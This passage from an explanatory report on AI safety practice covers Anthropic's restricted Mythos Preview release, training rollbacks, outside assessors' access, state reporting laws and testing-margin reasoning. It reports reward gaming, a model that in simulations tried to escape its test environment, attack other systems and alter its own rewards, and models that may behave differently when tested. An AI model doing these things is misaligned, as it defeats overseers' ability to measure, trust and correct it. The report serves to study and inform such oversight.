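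If the staff quoted by Axios are right, the two companies are holding back the models they understand least. In that case, internal use has run ahead of safety understanding more than public release has.

### Delays, outside assessors and reporting laws

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company holding back a model for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. thezvi could think of only one earlier model that its developer had at first withheld entirely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

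Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of the delay, and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime. He is defending his own company, but a delay of about four months is long in a field where leading developers release several models a year. It also helped that hacking is fairly easy to test, since an attack on software either works or fails, and that Anthropic could tell when it had better safeguards in place. A company would find it much harder to know when a delay over misalignment had served its purpose.

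Companies have also slowed down at the training stage. ITmedia reports that Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April the company stopped changing its training environments (the sets of tasks it uses for reinforcement learning) for about a month while it checked them, and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. According to Cotra, after this year's incidents both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed reinforcement learning.

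Outside assessors are gaining access as well. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review that month. It cannot veto the reports these staff write, but it can still require narrow cuts. Such cuts can matter a great deal, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had relied on. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

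Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed the change. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs called it better than nothing but said six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up.

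Anthropic's wider search for hacking incidents supports Krell. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records for closer review. Six people working full time would need about 13 years to read them at one minute each, so Anthropic had Claude read them. Assessors will probably have to use AI in the same way, and their findings will then depend partly on whether they can trust that AI.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises two state laws that require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law sets a minimum time for testing. The reporting deadlines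 start only once a company knows about an incident, so they would not have brought the January hacking case to light any sooner.

The laws may do less about internal use. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models. But Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

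### Learning from use

Some safety knowledge comes only from use. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000 tests, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion real conversations. Customers also try things that no tester thought of, and their requests do not look like tests. METR (2026) used this kind of evidence when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, basing part of its confidence on the fact that the model was already in public use.

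Engineers have also made many things safe without a full theory of them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Manufacturers can find out how much pressure a boiler withstands by testing it well beyond its working pressure, even if they can't explain how its metal fails.

Anthropic similarly studied reward gaming. It suspected that flawed training environments were making its models dangerous, so it trained a model on 80 environments that a model had gamed or could game. ITmedia reports that, in simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and change its own rewards. Before this training, the model had done nothing comparably dangerous, and neither had the models Anthropic had released. The company therefore learned that one kind of training can cause such behaviour, and that removing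 the flawed environments should help, without having to explain what had changed inside the network. It does not claim that reward gaming is the only cause.

Learning from use can cause harm, however. Engineers learned much of what they know about boilers from explosions. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and led the state to regulate boilers. People could learn from such disasters because each one was limited and obvious, and new boilers were much like old ones. An AI system that altered the results of safety research undetected would leave far less evidence to learn from, and some of the harms that companies test for may be irreversible.

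The next model may also improve on the last by more than the trend predicts. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and wants to stop before they reach some dangerous ability. If progress is steady, it needs a margin of at least three months of progress between its latest model and that ability, or a later model may gain the ability before the next test. To allow for a model that arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did in writing exploits, the company needs a margin of ten months. If progress has also doubled in speed, the three months between tests bring as much progress as six months did before, and the margin has to be thirteen months at the old rate.

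A safety margin of about a year would have covered the sudden gains measured on broad capability indexes so far. But to apply such a margin, a company has to know how far its models are from the dangerous ability. It can estimate this for hacking from a long series of tests. It has no such series for the ability to evade human control, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could make that ability seem further away than it is.

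A company could accept a smaller margin if it tested more often, for example on checkpoints saved during training. Finetuning each checkpoint on the dangerous task, as in Snell and colleagues' method, might also give a warning before staff began using a model with the ability.
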